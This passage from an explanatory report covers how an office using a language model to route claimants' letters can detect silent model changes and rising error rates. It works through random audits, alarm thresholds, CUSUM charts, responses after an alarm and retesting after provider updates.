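Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 20% risk of deteriorating without treatment. Doctors treat them all and prevent half of the cases, so 10 deteriorate instead of 20. The model now seems to predict twice the actual risk. If the hospital lowers the prediction to 10%, doctors may leave the next 100 such patients untreated, in which case about 20 will deteriorate. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, nobody observes what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment.

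A letter's right destination doesn't depend on where the model sends it, so this is less of a risk for the office. But once the office delegates a letter, the recorded destination is the model's own answer, so anyone who later used those records to recalibrate the scores would be checking the model's answers against themselves. If forms get faster replies, claimants may also start using them for complicated matters that they would once have explained in a letter, which would make the forms harder to sort.

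### Changes behind a fixed model name

A hospital can run the same version of a clinical model for years, but an office that uses a language model through a provider's API may not have that choice. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked four models in September 2025 whether to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the same service.

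The fourth, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name, but it showed a significantly different pattern of preferences when given the same prompts. In 2025 it had favoured founders with French names over founders with white American names by 0.30 standard deviations, and in 2026 it did not favour them. The change in the overall pattern passed the study's strictest test, but no single change did, and the 2025 responses did not include a record of which model had produced them. However, a repeat five weeks after the 2026 test found no detectable change, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference.

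Facchini also read the providers' documents and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for gemini-3.7-flash with gemini-3.8-flash. It announced the change in a changelog but not in the responses. In July, Anthropic brought back its Fable 5 model with the same weights and a new safety filter. Notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months, and OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months in cases where their policies stated six.

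Faults can also change a model's behaviour. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks.

Several groups have built cheap detectors for such changes:

| Study | How the detector works | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* | Sends the letter "x" every hour and compares the probabilities of the first token of the reply | 37 suspected changes at 189 API endpoints in just over four months |
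| *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* | Finds prompts where two first tokens are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the model tips the balance | Lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days |
| *KBF* | Asks for facts at the edge of the model's knowledge, where even its wrong answers are repeatable | 7 of 28 endpoints inconsistent with the model they were supposed to serve |

The rates differ partly because the studies watched different services. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, which many companies host, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied companies that resell access to other firms' models. The methods also have different requirements. Chauvin and colleagues' method needs token probabilities, which only 23%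 of the endpoints they could reach on one large gateway supplied. The other two need only text, and Fang and colleagues put the cost of an audit at about $0.67 even for GPT-6 Astra.

These detectors can show that a model has changed, but not whether it now missorts more letters. The first can detect a single step of extra training, which might make no difference to the office. None of them would detect a new claim form, an edited prompt or a tool that returns its data in a different format. They would also miss a change in what staff give the system, such as emails from landlords, which staff might add because they found it useful but which the office's test letters did not include.

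### Auditing the letters that nobody checks

Clerks still check the free-text letters that score below 0.90, but those checks cannot reveal errors among the letters the office accepts unchecked, which is the selective labels problem again. Suppose the office sets up a new team for housing appeals and the model keeps sending those appeals to the old team, with scores above 0.90. No clerk sees those letters, so the error rate among the checked ones stays at 19%. Complaints are a poor substitute for checking because they arrive late and many claimants will never know why a reply was slow.

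The office therefore has to check a random sample of the letters it accepts. Each month it draws 130 of the 2,600, and a clerk sorts them without seeing the model's answers. At 3 per letter, this costs 390 a month, a twelfth of the 4,680 that delegation saves compared with checking everything.

A second clerk needs to settle any disagreement between the first clerk and the model, because the first clerk's mistakes would make the model's 2% error rate look like about 4.4%. This adds only about six letters a month to the checking.

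The office could audit fewer letters if it accepted a longer wait for a result. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) examines random audits of product changes that a company has released without a full experiment. Its statistical test is valid at any audit rate above zero, and a higher rate mainly produces a result sooner.

### Setting the alarm

If the error rate is still 2%, the office should expect about 2.6 errors in 130 letters, but the number will vary by chance. The office has to decide how many errors should raise an alarm:

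| Alarm at | False alarms, if the rate is still 2% | Chance of an alarm in a month, if the rate has risen to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 errors | 12% of months | 90% |
| 7 errors | 2% of months | 67% |
| 9 errors | 0.1% of months | 38% |

An alarm at seven errors is a reasonable compromise. It has about an 18% chance of going off falsely at least once in a year, and if the error rate rises to 6%, it goes off in about two months out of three. Each month at 6% adds 104 errors, which cost 6,240. If the answer key came from only one clerk, the same alarm would go off falsely in about a third of months.

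A month without an alarm is weak evidence that the estimate still holds. Three errors in 130 letters is close to the expected number, but it puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at nearly 6%. If nothing changed over three months, their results can be pooled, and eight errors in 390 letters would lower the bound to about 3.7%.

The total can also hide a problem with one kind of letter. If the error rate on accepted free-text letters rose to 8% while forms stayed at 2%, the overall rate would be 4.3%, still below the office's 5% limit. The alarm would go off in only about a third of months, although the office should no longer be delegating those letters. The office should count errors on forms and free-text letters separately, and audit free-text letters at a higher rate than forms.

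### Updating the evidence after every letter

A monthly count starts again from zero on the first of each month, so it can split a run of errors between two months. Hospitals that monitor surgeons often use a *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart instead, which they update after every operation. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the formula, where *c*₀ is the normal failure rate and *c*ₐ is the lowest unacceptable one:

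new total = max(0, old total + *W*)

*W* = ln(*c*ₐ/*c*₀) after a failure

*W* = ln((1 − *c*ₐ)/(1 − *c*₀)) after a success

With rates of 2% and 6%, each wrong answer adds 1.10 to the office's total and each right answer subtracts 0.042, so about 26 right answers cancel one wrong one. The total never falls below zero. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgical performance, explains that this limit prevents a long run of good results from delaying the detection of a later decline.

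The office then chooses a limit for the total. A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but slower detection. With a limit of 4.7, the office would get a false alarm about once every 62 months, as it would with the monthly alarm at seven errors. If the error rate rose to 6%, the chart would raise an alarm after about 150 audited letters on average, or 1.2 months. A count at the end of each month would take 1.5 months, even if the rise began on the first of the month. The difference is greater for a large rise. At an error rate of 12%, the chart's alarm would come after about 45 letters, or ten days' worth. The office could get part of this benefit by sounding the monthly alarm as soon as the seventh error appears.

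A CUSUM chart will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that limits the chance of ever raising one. To detect problems sooner, the method uses prediction-powered inference to combine human grades with a second model's grades. In one test on a small language model, harder questions pushed the average error rate past the permitted level at step 280. With one human grade and 15 model grades per step, the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for human grades alone. With GPT-4.1, a more accurate grader, it came at about step 450.

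That method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which could be a serious drawback for the office. If the rate were 2% for two years and then rose to 6%, the average would take another six years to pass 5%. The office would have to start a new average regularly and divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among all the averages.

### What to do after an alarm

The office should stop delegating the affected letters as soon as an alarm goes off, and have clerks sort them while the model keeps running without its decisions being used. If the office cannot tell which letters are affected, it should stop delegating all of them. In five days, it receives about 400 letters that the model would have accepted, which is enough to repeat the test it set for forms. That test allows up to 12 errors. The office should not count the letters that set off the alarm, because their error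 rate is probably high partly by chance.

| What the new letters show | What the office should do |
|---|---|
| No more than 12 errors in 400, with no kind of letter standing out | Resume delegation and reset the chart to zero |
| More errors at every score, but still fewest at the highest scores | Recalibrate the scores or raise the cut-off, then test the new rule on fresh letters |
| Errors concentrated in one kind of letter | Hand off that kind, and resume the rest if they pass on their own |
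| High scores no safer than low ones | Withdraw the model and test it again as if it were new |

Recalibrating and raising the cut-off often have the same effect. If the corrected scores are lower but in the same order, fewer letters reach 0.90. Neither would help with the housing appeals, because the model gets them wrong with high confidence. The office would have to hand off those letters or add the new team to the prompt.

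Some errors are serious enough that the office should stop delegating after the first one, without waiting for a seventh. If the audit finds one missed court date, the office should stop delegating letters of that kind the same day. Pan and colleagues recommend stronger responses to an agent's failures as the risk becomes more severe. These start with extra logging and include pausing the agent, requiring a person's approval, blocking the action and isolating the system. The office should decide in advance who may stop delegation, so that a clerk who finds a serious error doesn't have to wait for a meeting.

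### Changes that need a new test first

Some changes are a reason to test again before anything goes wrong. Clinical practice shows why even an improvement needs a test. Researchers rebuilt EuroSCORE with data from 22,381 patients in 43 countries, and the new version, EuroSCORE II, replaced the original in 2011. At a Dutch hospital, 2.4% of 2,296 patients died. According to *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model*, the median predicted risk was 10.7% with one form of the old model and 1.6% with the new one. (The average prediction would be somewhat higher than the median, because a few patients have very high risks.)

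The new version did much worse at a Latin American hospital 2,600 metres above sea level. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* reports that 7.9% of its 1,486 patients died, 2.5 times as many as EuroSCORE II predicted. A simpler form of the original EuroSCORE was closer, with 1.5 times as many deaths as predicted. So an update that improves predictions at one hospital can make them worse at another.

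For a hospital, testing an updated model may matter more than choosing how to update it. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* cites a comparison in which many updating methods improved predictions by similar amounts.

The office can compare two versions of a language model with less work than a hospital needs to compare two risk models. Balachandran (2026) points out in *Pay Only for Disagreement* that the difference between the versions' error rates depends only on the cases where their answers differ. Suppose the old and new versions disagree on 100 of the 2,600 letters. Clerks grade those 100 and find that only the old version was right on 55, only the new one on 30, and neither on 15. The new version makes 25 more errors, which raises the error rate by about one percentage point. If the versions had disagreed on only 20 letters, the office would have known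 without any grading that the error rate had risen by at most 0.8 points.

This comparison requires access to both versions, so the office should start it as soon as the provider announces a retirement. It measures only the difference between the versions' error rates, so the office also needs a current error rate for the old version from the audit. The new version's confidence scores may also mean something different, so the office has to test its cut-off again. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of cases and on a fresh set. The fixed set lets the office compare versions on the same cases, and the fresh set can include kinds of letter that did not exist when the office chose the fixed set.

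| Change | What the office should do before delegation continues |
|---|---|
| The provider replaces or retires a version | Compare both versions on the same letters, then test the cut-off with the new scores |
| Someone edits the prompt or a tool | Make the same comparison, and for an agent, rerun the tasks that use the edited part |
| The office changes its teams, forms or scanner | Hand off the affected letters until a fresh sample passes |
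| Staff bring a new kind of case | Hand off all such cases until they pass a test of their own |
| The mix shifts among kinds of letter already tested | Recalculate the overall error rate from the rate for each kind, with no new grading |

The office can follow these rules only for changes it knows about. If a detector suggests that the model has changed without an announcement from the provider, the office can double its audit for a month, which adds another 390.
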